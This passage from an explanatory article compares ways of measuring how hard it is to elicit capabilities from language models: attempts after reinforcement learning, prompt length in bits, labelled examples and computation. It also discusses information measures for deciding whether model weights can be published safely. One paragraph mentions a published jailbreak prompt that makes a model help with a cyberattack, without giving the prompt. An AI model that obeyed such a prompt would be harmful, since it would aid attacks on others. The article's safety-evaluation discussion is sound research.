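Reinforcement learning therefore reduces the number of attempts needed to solve most of these problems, but greatly increases it for a few. In runs that Yang controlled from start to finish, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3,000 new problems, the trained versions solved more problems than the base model up to about 200 attempts, and fewer from there up to 4,096. The trained model is the better choice for someone who can make only one attempt, even if the base model could solve more problems with enough attempts.

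### What each measure leaves out

The same prompt can take little effort by one of the four measures and a lot by another. A prompt from the search program GEPA is about a page long, so it contains at most several thousand bits, but finding it can take thousands of runs and two sets of labelled examples.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | The length of the finished prompt, data or weight change | The search for it, and the time it takes to run |
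| Labelled examples | How many solved problems the evaluators used | How informative each one is, and how they chose it |
| Attempts | How many answers the model may give to each question | The cost of each answer, and of recognising a correct one |
| Computation | The operations used for searching, training and answering | Labelled data, human expertise, and whether the prompt gave the answer away |

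For tasks whose answers a program can check, task complexity is informative only with a limit on running time. One such task is proving that P ≠ NP. If a proof exists in a standard formal system, a program that might fit in a few kilobytes can find it by listing all possible proofs in order of length and checking each one, although nobody could wait for it to finish. Without a time limit, C(T_δ) would then be only a few kilobytes, and even a model that had memorized the proof could get almost no credit.

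The number of attempts needed to get a correct answer is a misleading measure of elicitation difficulty when nobody can recognise the correct answer. A programmer can run a hundred versions of a program through a set of tests and keep the one that passes, but a patient who gets a hundred different diagnoses from a model can't tell which one is right.

Computation is the easiest of the four measures to convert into money, but it can make elicitation seem easy when the prompt contains the answers. For example, copying a proof into a prompt takes almost no computation, even if having a model find that proof might take an enormous amount.

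One person might spend months searching for a 500-byte prompt that makes a model help with a cyberattack, but once they publish it, anyone can paste it in. For these later users, the prompt's length is a better guide to the difficulty than the time the original search took. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using I(T_δ; θ) to judge whether it is safe to publish a model's weights. If the model holds little information about a dangerous task, publishing it should not make the task much easier. But nobody has a good way to estimate C(T_δ), the length without the model, so developers can't calculate I(T_δ; θ) yet.
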